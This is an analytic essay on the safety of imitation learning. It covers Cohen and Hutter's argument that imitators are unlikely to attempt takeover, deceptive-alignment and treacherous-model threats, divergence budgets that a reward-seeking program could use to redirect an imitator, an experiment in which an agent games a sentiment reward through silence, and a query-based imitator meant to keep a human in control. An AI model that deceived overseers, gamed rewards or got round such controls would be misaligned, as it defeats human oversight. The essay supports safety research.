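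But the director has to guard every pivotal decision, while the imitator may need only one. If she has an independent 90% chance of recognising each decision, her chance of guarding them all is 81% when there are two and 12% when there are 20. She also has to look at every order to find the important ones. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* addresses this problem in Pac-Man. It counts the attention a teacher devotes to watching as well as the advice given, and proposes that teacher and student share the job of deciding when advice is needed.

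The director's protection fails if the imitator knows that a decision is sensitive and she doesn't. Suppose the manager has to approve a $300 update to the ordering software, and a setting in the update would let one supplier approve its own invoices. An imitator that has read the technical manual might recognise this, while the director may see only a routine purchase, even if she knows far more about the business in general. She may also be guarding the wrong outcomes if the imitator's aim concerns a supplier and not her own firm.

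### Knowing whatever a model knows

Christiano would address this problem by requiring the learner to have all the knowledge contained in any of its hypotheses. In the discussion of michaelcohen's 2021 post, he wrote that a learner should be "epistemically competitive with an attacker" inside one of its hypotheses. The attacker he had in mind had noticed which decisions were important.

Suppose a general predictor is reading one of a million data streams, has no information about which, and 1,000 of the streams feed important decisions. A hypothesis that treats all streams alike gives each a probability of one in a million. A second hypothesis contains agents who simulate only the important streams, so it gives each of those a probability of one in a thousand. The second hypothesis therefore gains a thousandfold advantage over the first whenever the predictor is working on an important decision,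 which is where a false prediction would do the most harm. Christiano's remedy is for the predictor itself to recognise that these decisions matter more and give them extra weight, which removes the advantage.

Kosoy was less worried about flaws in a predictor's starting assumptions. She argued that a bias would mostly favour attackers from worlds that fit it, and that these attackers would tend to share the bias. They would then target other worlds like their own, and so compete less well with the true hypothesis. Christiano still found it frightening to rely on getting the starting assumptions right, because an attacker might exploit any remaining gap.

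Equal knowledge may not be enough if the learner has no reason to use it for protection. Hubinger argued that a harmful program and a helpful one could have the same planning ability and differ only in their goals. Almost any simple goal would give the harmful program a reason to behave well during training, while a goal that captured what people want would be complicated and so harder to find in training. Kosoy replied that her abstaining program wouldn't need a complicated goal.

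Christiano gives a more general version of his requirement in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he asks for a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter illustrates this with a program that writes a story by copying from a book. An overseer more intelligent than the program might still miss the copying, because it can't search every book. An overseer that met Christiano's requirement would know about the copying, because the program's computation contains that information. It would also know about the invoice setting in the $300 update.

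This standard is very demanding. If one program studies neural networks and another studies democratic institutions, the overseer has to match whatever each of them has good reason to believe. Christiano also considers a weaker version in which the overseer has to match only the program it is supervising and can examine that program's workings.

Even then, the overseer learns only what the program knows now. A program that will misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 may have no belief yet about whether it will. Christiano proposed searching for such failures using descriptions of situations, such as the program seeing the factors, so that nobody has to find the factors first. Shah thought this made a guarantee more plausible, but warned that the search would have to find every situation in which the program would turn against its overseers.

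The program may not need to recognise these decisions when they arise. Shah describes a case that Hubinger raised, in which training stores the results of a search for treacherous strategies in a network's parameters, like a lookup table. For example, an imitator might contain a fixed rule that chooses the first bidder for any contract longer than nine years. It could follow the rule without any belief about why long contracts matter, so an overseer that shared all its beliefs would still miss the danger. The overseer would have to understand the whole training process to find it. An imitator that queries the manager whenever its models disagree avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't have to judge which decisions are important.

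## Whether one divergent choice is enough or a sustained change is needed

Suppose the purchasing manager's imitator recognises a chance to send $2 million of the firm's money to an account abroad, and takes it. If the bank can't recover the money, this one departure does all the damage, and the imitator can place ordinary orders from then on. But suppose the bank can reverse the payment for two years if somebody asks. The manager checks the accounts every month, and at each check there is a 99% chance that she would report such a payment. To keep the money where it is, the imitator has to say nothing at 24 checks in a row.

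If the manager would make the payment herself one time in 10,000, forcing it takes 9.2 nats. Each of the 24 silences takes another 4.6, so the cover-up takes about 110 nats, twelve times as much as the theft. Better timing can't reduce the total, because making an event of probability p certain always takes at least ln(1/p) nats, and the theft and the silences together count as one event.

### What the imitator does next

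An imitator that returns to normal after the theft does what it predicts the manager would do on finding $2 million missing, which is to phone the bank. Premise 5, that the effect lasts after the policy returns to normal, is therefore false in this case, and an imitator that has learned her habits better reverses the theft more reliably.

A careless manager would make the theft easier to sustain. If she overlooked the payment 90% of the time at each check, it would stay hidden for two years in 8% of runs without further divergence, and guaranteeing that it stayed hidden would take only 2.5 nats. The divergence needed for a lasting effect therefore depends on how the demonstrator would respond to that effect, and a long-lasting effect may need no further divergence.

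A capable policy could look for one divergent act after which it can get what it wants by behaving as expected. Suppose it wants to deny a supplier any business over 200 tenders, and the manager would choose that supplier half the time. Turning the supplier down at every tender produces 139 nats of divergence from the manager's behaviour. Signing an exclusive contract with the supplier's rival, which she would do one time in a hundred, produces 4.6. The contract would then oblige her to turn the supplier down too, so doing so adds no further divergence. If no such act exists, the policy has to keep diverging, which increases both its total divergence and the chance that somebody notices.

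### The argument that a takeover would be a bad imitation

The strongest reply to the concentrated-deviation argument rests on the fact that the more ambitious a campaign is, the less it resembles anything a person has done. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program that has learned to imitate people would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A program that did both would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" and easy to distinguish from one. Since training pushes programs towards being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter want anyone who predicts such a disaster to justify every step.

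The minimum divergence needed to change a probability supports Cohen and Hutter's reply. If people with the imitator's opportunities would take over the world in one run out of 10²⁰, making a takeover certain would require at least 46 nats of divergence from those people. The reply doesn't extend to smaller harms, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim that it does. For example, always awarding the steel to the first mill looks like something the manager would do, because she would choose that mill half the time.

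It also matters when the imitation becomes poor. A takeover would be easy to tell from human behaviour once it was under way, but if the program matched people until then, testers would have found nothing. So the reply depends on whether imitation training would ever produce a program that waits before deviating.

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitators are dangerous, three of which don't depend on timing. In two, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the imitator needs some planning ability to predict people well, and the part that plans starts to seek control. In the third, from Gwern Branwen, the imitator infers that its recent output belongs to a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author wouldn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation would describe a takeover without including a workable plan.

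### Three accounts of a well-timed departure

Christiano's argument about simulated beings who try to influence a predictor fits a rare departure most closely. Cohen and Hutter name the argument after Descartes' demon. The beings broadcast random data, hoping that a predictor somewhere is modeling exactly that data. If they reproduce the human record, the predictor gives weight to what they broadcast, and they can then broadcast a "mistake" at a moment they choose. Christiano thinks the argument could be correct for real systems, but not that it is likely to be.

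Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation is always available. The beings have to pick their data from some distribution over important worlds that they could exploit, and a predictor could instead suppose that its data came from that distribution with no beings involved. Christiano had suggested that the beings might have an advantage because specifying where in a world the data comes from takes a great deal of information. But the beings have to specify the same location, which takes just as much information.

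Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe that something like a demon is producing our own experiences. Christiano had resisted a similar inference in the comments on michaelcohen's 2021 post. He expected the simplest good predictor that fits on a computer to reason about which parts of reality matter and focus on those, but he didn't conclude that reality works that way. The shortest program for a predictor can differ from the best account of the world, so the comparison with our own beliefs may not settle the matter.

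David Krueger argues that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might see some human actions that fit the simpler description, adopt it, and then pursue X without restraint when a similar situation comes up. Cohen and Hutter object that the imitator has to explain all its data with one model, and that a model in which people act like people almost everywhere but like perfect optimisers in certain contexts would be strangely cumbersome. They also deny that human actions would ever fit the simpler description, since even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first take over the world to make sure that it comes out well.

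Their third target adapts Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment. A neural network contains a part that can imitate people and a subagent with its own goal. During training, the subagent approves every accurate imitation so that training does not change it. After deployment, it stops approving them and acts on its own goal.

This plan requires the subagent to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training changes its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that predicting people doesn't require these beliefs. The subagent exists only because it helps the network predict, and the network finishes each prediction before training next adjusts the parameters. A subagent that treated the end of the computation as the end of its environment would help it predict just as well.

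Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a subagent could protect itself. Its only useful action during training is to output "yes", which a constant could do, so training should put the parameters that implement the subagent to better use. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the performer of a recording, and then receives only pictures. Its skill with recordings fades as the parameters adapt to pictures. The subagent can't prevent a similar loss by choosing its outputs cleverly, since only one output is acceptable.

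Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive and that some network designs complicate it. They add that the examples in the 2019 paper involve agents trained on rewards, while Hubinger holds that its conclusions apply to any kind of machine learning. Their points about belief don't help against a fixed rule, such as the one that picks the first bidder for any contract longer than nine years. If the training data contains no such contract, the rule never causes an error that training could correct. Training would also be less likely to produce such a rule, unless it came with something useful.

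All three replies try to show that dangerous models would have a low weight or would not survive training. If a program only imitates, the manager has little to fear from models that would betray her when their total weight is one in a million. But a second program that is searching for reward could find the unlikely behaviour and follow it, and this would take only about 14 nats of divergence from the imitator.

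### Unable or unwilling

Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper in a forum post, also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. In the comments, Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but called the reasoning weak. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody was able to, and that we have "zero data" on what a person with the ability would do. Barnett thought imitators were probably safe because they would not be powerful enough, not because they would have human motives. He doubted that this would hold up as a long-run strategy.

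Grilo answered that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth long before they could control the world, and that people usually gain power gradually. He added that many imitators would exist at once and keep each other in check. Barnett agreed that a good imitator would share the human reluctance to take huge risks. But he thought many people would take $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could keep and spend it, and he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would do it.

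Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, asked whom the imitator would imitate. Some people want most of humanity dead, and a faithful copy of one of them would not be safe. Grilo replied that such groups would not be able to afford the most powerful models. In Miller's scenario, the imitator would not need to deviate from the demonstrator, since the harm would come from the demonstrator's own behavior.

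It is also uncertain whether imitators stay weak. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train imitators on nearly everything people have written, so an imitator could plan with broader knowledge than any individual has. Software tools make it faster and let it search far more possibilities than a person can. The paper suggests that an imitator might exceed human abilities just by copying itself.

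The manager has never cornered the steel market, because one firm's orders are too small. An imitator that buys for 10,000 firms could do it. No record shows what she would do with that much buying power, so the imitator has to extrapolate from what she did with less. The low probability of a takeover in Cohen and Hutter's argument is based on how people act in familiar situations, and the imitator's abilities may put it in unfamiliar ones.

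### One charge for a permanent change

An imitator can also continue its own departures if it treats its past actions as evidence about the person it imitates. The imitator that phoned the bank treated the theft as an event that the manager would have to deal with. It could instead have inferred from the strange payment in the history that she may be the sort of person who makes strange payments. Any program that predicts the next item from everything before it, as a language model does, can draw this inference.

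Suppose the firm moves to a new building, and for the next 5,000 orders the manager would choose evenly between a cheap, unreliable supplier and a more expensive one. The imitator gives a weight of 99.9% to a model that predicts this behavior and 0.1% to a model in which she always picks the cheap supplier after the move. The records contain no evidence against the second model, because the firm has never moved before.

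A policy that always picks the cheap supplier diverges from the manager by 5,000 × ln 2, or 3,466 nats. It diverges from the imitator by only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. After ten cheap orders, the imitator's weight on the always-cheap model has risen from 0.1% to 51%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. Those first ten orders use 6.2 of the 6.9 nats. From then on, the imitator expects cheap orders, so thousands more of them cost almost nothing. (If the imitator learned only from orders that the manager placed herself, its weights would not change, and the same policy would use about 3,461 nats.)

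The imitator in this example is excellent by the standard used in training, since the divergence from the manager to the imitator is about 0.001 nats over all 5,000 orders. The always-cheap policy can still be far from the manager, because KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule that two points close to a third must be close to each other. In the extreme case, described by Proposition 1 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* and illustrated by Firm Z, a policy has a small divergence from the imitator but an infinite one from the demonstrator.

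The main result of the paper, which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, generalises the example of the move. The imitator is a Bayesian one that uses the universal prior, so its models include every program that outputs probabilities. A second program pursues an objective U, within a budget of divergence from the imitator. Theorem 1 concerns any event E that has never happened before. When E happens, there is a policy that does almost as well on U as any policy could, by the imitator's own predictions of how the world will respond, and that satisfies

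KL(policy to imitator, from E onwards) < [ K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d ] × ln 2 nats.

K stands for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies something.

| Term | What the bits describe |
|---|---|
| K(U) | The objective. "Add up all the rewards" is very short. |
| K(E) | The event that triggers the change. "The firm has moved" is short if earlier models already describe where the firm is. |
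| K(v × ξ) | A stopping point for the search for a good policy: the target score v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator's models jointly gave to the history so far. |
| d | A small constant for the code that searches, updates probabilities and checks whether E has happened. |

The proof constructs a twin for each model of the manager. The twin makes the same predictions as the original before E, but afterwards it predicts the actions of a near-optimal policy for U. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits of code, where Δ is the total in the square brackets. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times its original's weight.

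Since the original and its twin make identical predictions until E, no evidence before E can change the ratio between them. When E happens, the twins together still have at least that fraction of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give any later sequence of actions at least that fraction of the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. Taking logarithms gives a divergence of at most Δ × ln 2. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a bound about twice as large. The proof supports the smaller one.)

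The bound does not depend on how many decisions remain. If Δ is 100 bits, the policy needs at most 69 nats, whether it goes on to place 100 orders or ten million. A campaign that would use thousands of nats measured against the manager uses at most 69 in total when measured against the imitator. The bound also holds in every run, not just on average, so capping the log-ratio of every trajectory at 69 nats would still allow the same policy.

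The stopping point is the hardest term to estimate. The search tries policies with more and more computation until one scores above a target. It can only calculate scores multiplied by ξ, so the target must also be multiplied by ξ. For a long history ξ is tiny, but it can still have a short description. If ξ is about 2^(−1,000,000), specifying a stopping point within 1% of the best possible score takes roughly 30 to 40 bits, most of them for the exponent. This adds 20 to 30 nats, and the number grows only slowly as the history gets longer.

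The twins behave like a human in most contexts and optimally in a special one. Cohen and Hutter called this kind of model cumbersome when they answered Krueger, and their two papers are consistent. The twins' extra code makes them unlikely, which is a reason not to worry much about an imitator acting alone. Theorem 1 shows how much a reward-seeking program must diverge from the imitator to follow the twins anyway.

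The theorem implies a disaster only if several further conditions hold. Near-maximal reward must require harmful behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that it might, for example if the surest route to reward is to seize control of the mechanism that delivers it. The program must also be capable enough to find such a policy, since the theorem shows only that one exists within the budget. Finally, the twins must be among the imitator's models. Cohen and colleagues suggest using linear-time programs as the models. These probably could not search exhaustively for good policies, but they could still have a simple bad habit, such as always buying from the cheap supplier.

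### Why more data barely helps

The amount of data does not appear in Theorem 1 either, so a longer record of the manager's orders does not directly justify a larger budget, even though the imitator would predict her orders better. The amount of data matters mainly through K(E), because the simplest things that have never happened get harder to describe as the record grows. To illustrate this, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compares the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event of the past month.

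Proposition 2 shows how slowly this difficulty grows. The length of the description of the simplest event still to come after t steps increases with t more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t.

The proof uses the step count as the event. "Step T has arrived" is always new when it happens, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some enormous numbers take very few bits to describe. For example, after a million orders, order one billion is still to come, and after a billion orders, order 10^100 is.

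The proposition doesn't limit how long the policy might have to wait, and the firm will close long before that last order. But the policy doesn't have to wait that long, because there is a power of two between any step and twice that step. After 10,000 orders, the next power of two is order 16,384, or 2¹⁴, and a program can specify it with little more than the number 14. A policy that imitates the manager until then will still have its whole budget.

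Real events are often much more noticeable than a round number. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no car has recorded, even though their developers have enormous datasets. It concludes that developers who use an imitator to restrain a goal-directed program should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation, and it proposes an imitator that asks for help instead.

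### The silent teacher

The silent teacher in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* came from a test of whether a language model can be diverted in this way. Mixtral was the agent's starting model and also played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was according to DistilBERT, a small model that rates sentiment. Cheerful students are plausibly a sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but a teacher shouldn't pursue students' cheerfulness above all else.

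Earlier systems subtract a penalty from the reward for every nat of divergence. When the researchers used this method, the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead limited the agent's total divergence per conversation, raising the limit gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

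Silence increased the agent's reward because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many such replies fit into 256 tokens when both sides stay silent. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. Like the switch to silence, this required divergence roughly only once.

The researchers then continued training with conversations of 512 tokens but the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20 nats. They should have become rarer if the average determined how strange the agent seemed. The researchers advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

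OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations from the original model and the two kinds of agent. The table shows how often it preferred the conversation with the smaller budget, counting the original model's budget as zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
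| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These results come from three training runs with 20 nats and three with 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its agent earned far less reward than the others. The comparisons therefore cover only agents that optimised successfully and don't show how often training finds the silent strategy.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* says that today's systems are too weak to precisely show the failure its theorem predicts. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the universal prior is an idealisation that no real system uses. The theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because "maximise U" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for an unrelated reason, so the experiment doesn't test that step. It does show an agent redirecting an imitator towards a simple habit and then continuing with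 little further divergence. The resulting teacher was unhelpful and probably seemed condescending, but the paper doesn't describe it as catastrophic.

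## An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions, so even an unlikely model adds some probability to the actions it predicts. A reward-seeking program can then amplify that probability. Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the purchasing manager to decide.

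### From weights to a query

Before each order, the imitator calculates a posterior weight for every model of the manager. This is the model's prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to each choice she made herself, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Orders the imitator placed on its own don't count as evidence about her.

It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a *top set*. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The developers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.01, the set can't hold more than 100 models, because the model ranked 101st has at most 1/101 of the combined weight of the top 101.

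For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. If the models agree completely, these minimum probabilities sum to 1. If they disagree, the sum is lower, and the shortfall is the query probability, θ:

θ = 1 − (sum of the minimum probabilities)

With probability θ, the manager chooses. Her answer then changes the models' weights.

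### One model departs at the furnace contract

Suppose α is 0.01 and three models remain. An accurate model, which predicts the manager perfectly, has 60% of the weight. A rough model, slightly wrong about gloves, has 30%. A treacherous model has the other 10%. It matches the accurate model except at the furnace contract, where it gives Firm Z a 99% chance. All three are in the top set.

| Choice | Accurate model | Rough model | Treacherous model | Minimum |
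|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves from Supplier A | 90% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Gloves from Supplier B | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Furnaces to Firm Z | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 99% | 0.0001% |
| Furnaces to another firm | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 1% | 1% |

The minimum probabilities for the gloves sum to 98%, so the imitator queries the manager 2% of the time. For the furnaces they sum to barely more than 1%, so it queries her 99% of the time. She will almost certainly choose another firm. The treacherous model gave that choice a probability of only 1%, so its weight drops from 10% to about 0.1% and it leaves the top set.

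Averaging the three models would have given Firm Z a 9.9% chance of being chosen. With this imitator, the chance is about two in a million, half from the imitator choosing Firm Z by itself and half from the manager choosing it when asked.

The treacherous model would have more influence over the steel contract, where the manager would choose either mill with probability 50%. If it gives the first mill 99% and the other two models predict her correctly, the minimum probabilities for the two mills are 50% and 1%, and the imitator queries her the remaining 49% of the time. She splits those queries evenly, so the first mill gets the contract 74.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% if the imitator had averaged the models. Taking the minimum protects well against actions the manager would almost never take, but it can increase a minor model's influence over choices she might make either way.

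In the comments on his 2021 post, michaelcohen wrote that if a treacherous model expects any outright error to trigger a query, its remaining option is to lower the probability of one thing the demonstrator might do and so raise the probability of another.

### Why one decision is not enough

Suppose the manager would take some action with probability p. While her true policy is in the top set, the minimum probability for that action can't be higher than p. The imitator therefore takes the action by itself with probability at most p, and queries lead to it with probability θp. Altogether,

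probability of the action ≤ p + θp = (1 + θ)p.

Since θ is at most 1, the action's probability can at most double. If the manager would never hire Firm Z, its probability stays at zero whatever the other models predict. (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends this imitator as a base policy because its own probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's.)

This blocks concentrated deviation. Forcing the furnace contract would require multiplying a probability by a million at one decision, but the imitator allows at most a factor of two. Its divergence from the manager at any decision is at most ln(1 + θ), which never exceeds 0.69 nats and is close to zero when the models agree. Premise 1 of the argument assumes there is no such separate limit on each decision. The imitator can guarantee this limit while still learning because it hands over the decisions it hasn't learned.

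Over a run, the factors multiply. Raising a one-in-a-million event to a probability of one half requires a factor of 500,000. Eighteen doublings give 262,144 and 19 give 524,288, so at least 19 decisions must raise the event's probability. If θ is only 0.1 at each decision, at least 138 are needed, and if θ is 0.01, at least 1,319. However the increases are spread out, the query probabilities must add up to at least ln(500,000), or about 13, on average over the runs in which the event happens. An outcome that the manager would almost never cause can therefore become likely only if there are many occasions on which she might be asked.

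### Small increases can add up

She might be asked and still not notice anything wrong. Suppose that at each of 269 small tenders she would choose a certain dealer with probability 5%. He would win none of them in about one run in a million. Suppose also that the top set contains her true policy and one rival model that assigns him zero probability at every one of these tenders.

The minimum probabilities are 95% for passing him over and zero for choosing him, so the imitator queries the manager 5% of the time. He can win only if the imitator queries her and she then chooses him, which has a 0.25% chance of happening per tender. His chance of losing all 269 tenders rises from one in a million to 51%.

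If the bidder kept losing, the manager would receive about 13 queries. Each time, she would probably pass him over, as usual, which would slightly increase the rival model's weight. The rival would lose all its weight the first time she chose him, but by then he would have won a tender. The factor of 1 + θ prevents a sudden departure at any one decision, but it still allows a slight bias over hundreds of decisions.

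A firm could prevent this by keeping a running total of the query probabilities and giving the manager every remaining decision before the total exceeds a limit c. As long as her true policy is in the top set, no event could then become more than eᶜ times as likely as it would be with her in charge. If c is 4.6, the factor is 100, and the dealer's chance of winning nothing stays below about one in 10,000. But an imitator that begins with no knowledge of the manager would reach such a low limit almost immediately, so the firm would have to start the count after a period of training.

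### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove limits that don't depend on counting queries in a particular run. Let w be the prior weight on the demonstrator's true policy, m the number of possible actions and t the number of steps, and let

S = m × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The table gives four of their theorems, each worked out for two actions, w = 10⁻³, α = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps. Theorems 4 and 5 apply to runs in which the true policy never leaves the top set.

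| Theorem | What it states | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited querying | The sum of θ³ over an endless run has an expected value of at most S | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2. Truth in the top set | The true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w | 90% |
| 4. KL bound | The divergence from imitator to demonstrator is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) | 4.5 × 10⁷ nats |
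| 5. Preserving unlikeliness | An event with probability P under the demonstrator has probability at most t²S/(27 × W³) under the imitator, where W solves W × e^W = (t²S/P)^(1/3)/3 | Below 100% only if P is below about e^(−3.6 × 10⁷) |

(Theorem 5 is in the form that its proof reaches. The published statement replaces W with a simpler expression made of logarithms.)

Theorem 1 shows that queries become rare, though they may never stop. Its proof starts from a bound on the squared disagreement between top models for a learner that sees every choice the demonstrator makes. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, and this extra factor of θ turns the square into a cube.

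Theorem 2 holds because the expected value of the inverse of the true policy's weight never increases as answers arrive. The inverse starts at 1/w, which is 1,000 in the example, and behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1,000 and plays only fair games without borrowing. Her chance of ever reaching $10,000 is at most 10%. Likewise, the true policy's weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 10⁻⁴, and the policy stays in the top set while its weight is above that.

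Theorem 4 is very weak at this scale. The factor of two means that each decision adds at most ln 2 nats, which limits the divergence over 1,000 decisions to about 693 nats, some 65,000 times less than the theorem allows. The theorem gives the lower of the two bounds only after about 3 × 10¹⁷ decisions, which would take more than eight billion years at one decision per second.

Under this bound, the divergence per step approaches zero, but the total can grow without limit. Suppose the query probability at step t is 1/√t. The cubes of these probabilities sum to only about 2.6 over an endless run, which Theorem 1 allows, but the probabilities themselves sum to about 200 over 10,000 steps and 2,000 over a million. Cohen mentioned this in the comments on michaelcohen's post as a reason to be careful when extending results from deterministic demonstrators to random ones. If every probability is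 0 or 1, a sequence that tends to zero must eventually stay at zero, so its sum is finite.

Theorem 5 comes closest to the guarantee that someone worried about a disaster would want, and it holds however bad the disaster could be. But in the example it is useful only for events whose probability under the manager starts with almost 16 million zeros after the decimal point. Past that point, doubling the number of zeros divides the bound by only about eight. The bound falls this slowly because Theorem 1 limits the average number of queries over all runs, so Cohen and colleagues have to allow for a rare event that consists of exactly the runs where querying continues far longer than usual.

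If the manager makes every choice and an ordinary Bayesian average only predicts her, the total divergence from her to the prediction is at most ln(1/w), or 6.9 nats in the example. Divergence in this direction puts little limit on how much probability the average gives to actions she would never take. The minimum limits divergence in the other, safer direction, but its known bounds are far looser.

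### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on their toy problem of the travel agent and her three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies whether the restaurant should have each of four features. A model of the agent assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each feature for each client, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, models. The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴.

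Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run, or 1.5% of all steps, with a spread of about 53 queries. No client ever quit. A client needs a recommendation on only three steps in eight, and on the other steps every model predicts that the agent does nothing, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

A snapshot at step 1,000 shows how cautious the imitator was. For one combination of features, the leading model gave the second client a probability of about 22%. Another model gave it 11%, although the evidence had made that model about four million times less likely than the leading one. The imitator used the lower figure because, when α is 10⁻¹⁴, a model must be far less likely than that to be removed.

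With these settings, Theorem 1 limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities (θ³) to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum can't exceed the sum of the query probabilities, which was presumably close to 487, so the algorithm can evidently perform far better than its proof guarantees. In the comments on michaelcohen's post, Cohen was 75% confident that the bound's dependence on the truth's prior weight is a flaw in the proof technique rather than in the algorithm.

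The experiment doesn't test concentrated deviation, though. Every model recommends restaurants with fixed probabilities, so none can behave well for years and then deviate at a chosen moment. The true policy was also one of the 531,441 models by design.

### If no model is exactly right

All of this depends on *realisability*, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models. Without it, the minimum probability the models assign to an action could be higher than the manager's, and the factor-of-two limit would no longer follow.

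michaelcohen's post gives a reason to think the assumption is less demanding here than elsewhere. A program that models the whole world has to model itself as part of it, whereas an imitator has to model only the demonstrator and can simply be larger than she is. Even so, Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model of a person will never match her exactly. They think it plausible that if the best available model rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they leave this unproved.

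A good approximation could drop out of the top set before it is needed. Suppose the model that best predicts the manager's large tenders is slightly worse than its rivals on small orders, and loses an average of 0.01 nats to them each time she answers a query about one. After 1,000 answers, it is about 22,000 times less likely than the leading model, which excludes it from the top set if α is 10⁻⁴. If the remaining models make the same mistake about the steel contract, the imitator will sign without asking her.

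Christiano suspected that a tighter bound would require dropping realisability. Kosoy hoped to do this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop in which a hypothesis may describe only part of reality. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether it would work.

### Choosing α

A smaller α makes the true policy less likely to leave the top set, but it keeps more models in the set, which leads to more queries. The table continues the example with two actions, w = 10⁻³ and 1,000 steps.

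| α | Maximum chance of losing the true policy | Maximum size of the top set | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 10,000 models | 4.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 1 million models | 3.6 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 1 billion models | 3.6 × 10¹² |

Once the true policy leaves the top set, the factor-of-two limit no longer applies, so a guarantee about Firm Z must include the chance of this happening. With α at 10⁻⁴, that chance could be as high as 10%, far more than the original one in a million. Keeping the total to a few in a million requires an α of about 10⁻⁹.

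One commenter on michaelcohen's post gave an example of how too large an α could fail. He imagined ten billion policies with equal prior weight. All except the true one imitate a human demonstrator until the human becomes distracted, and then kill the human. Until then, all the policies make the same predictions, so their weights stay equal. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set contains only 10,000 of them, and if ties break at random, the true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, nothing triggers a query before the killing.

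Once the demonstrator is dead, the policies disagree, so the imitator queries the demonstrator and observes no action. Models that predict doing nothing gain weight until the imitator stops acting too. As the commenter noted, the imitator's records would then look as if the demonstrator had always intended to get killed. With α below one in ten billion, the top set would include every policy, and the true policy's disagreement with the others would trigger a query in time.

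Developers can't calculate the right α because it depends on w, and they don't know which model is true. If the prior weight halves with every bit of program length, a 1,000-bit model of the manager has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Christiano thought the figure for a human was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make the first decisions alone and using the resulting posterior as a new prior. This could raise w quickly if many wrong models make early mistakes, but it helps little against models that behave correctly throughout that period.

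### When the manager is tired or away

Theorems 4 and 5 also require a fair environment. The manager, like her suppliers, has to treat past orders the same way no matter who placed them. If she becomes less careful because the imitator has handled the last 500 orders well, her answers no longer follow the policy she would follow if she did all the work herself. Tiredness from answering too many queries would have the same effect.

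Even an identical order can have different side effects. Another comment on michaelcohen's post points out that a malign model might influence the world through the physical effects of running its computation, rather than through its predictions. The imitator has to evaluate the models in its top set, including any treacherous ones, to find the minimum, and the limit on their predictions doesn't cover these physical effects.

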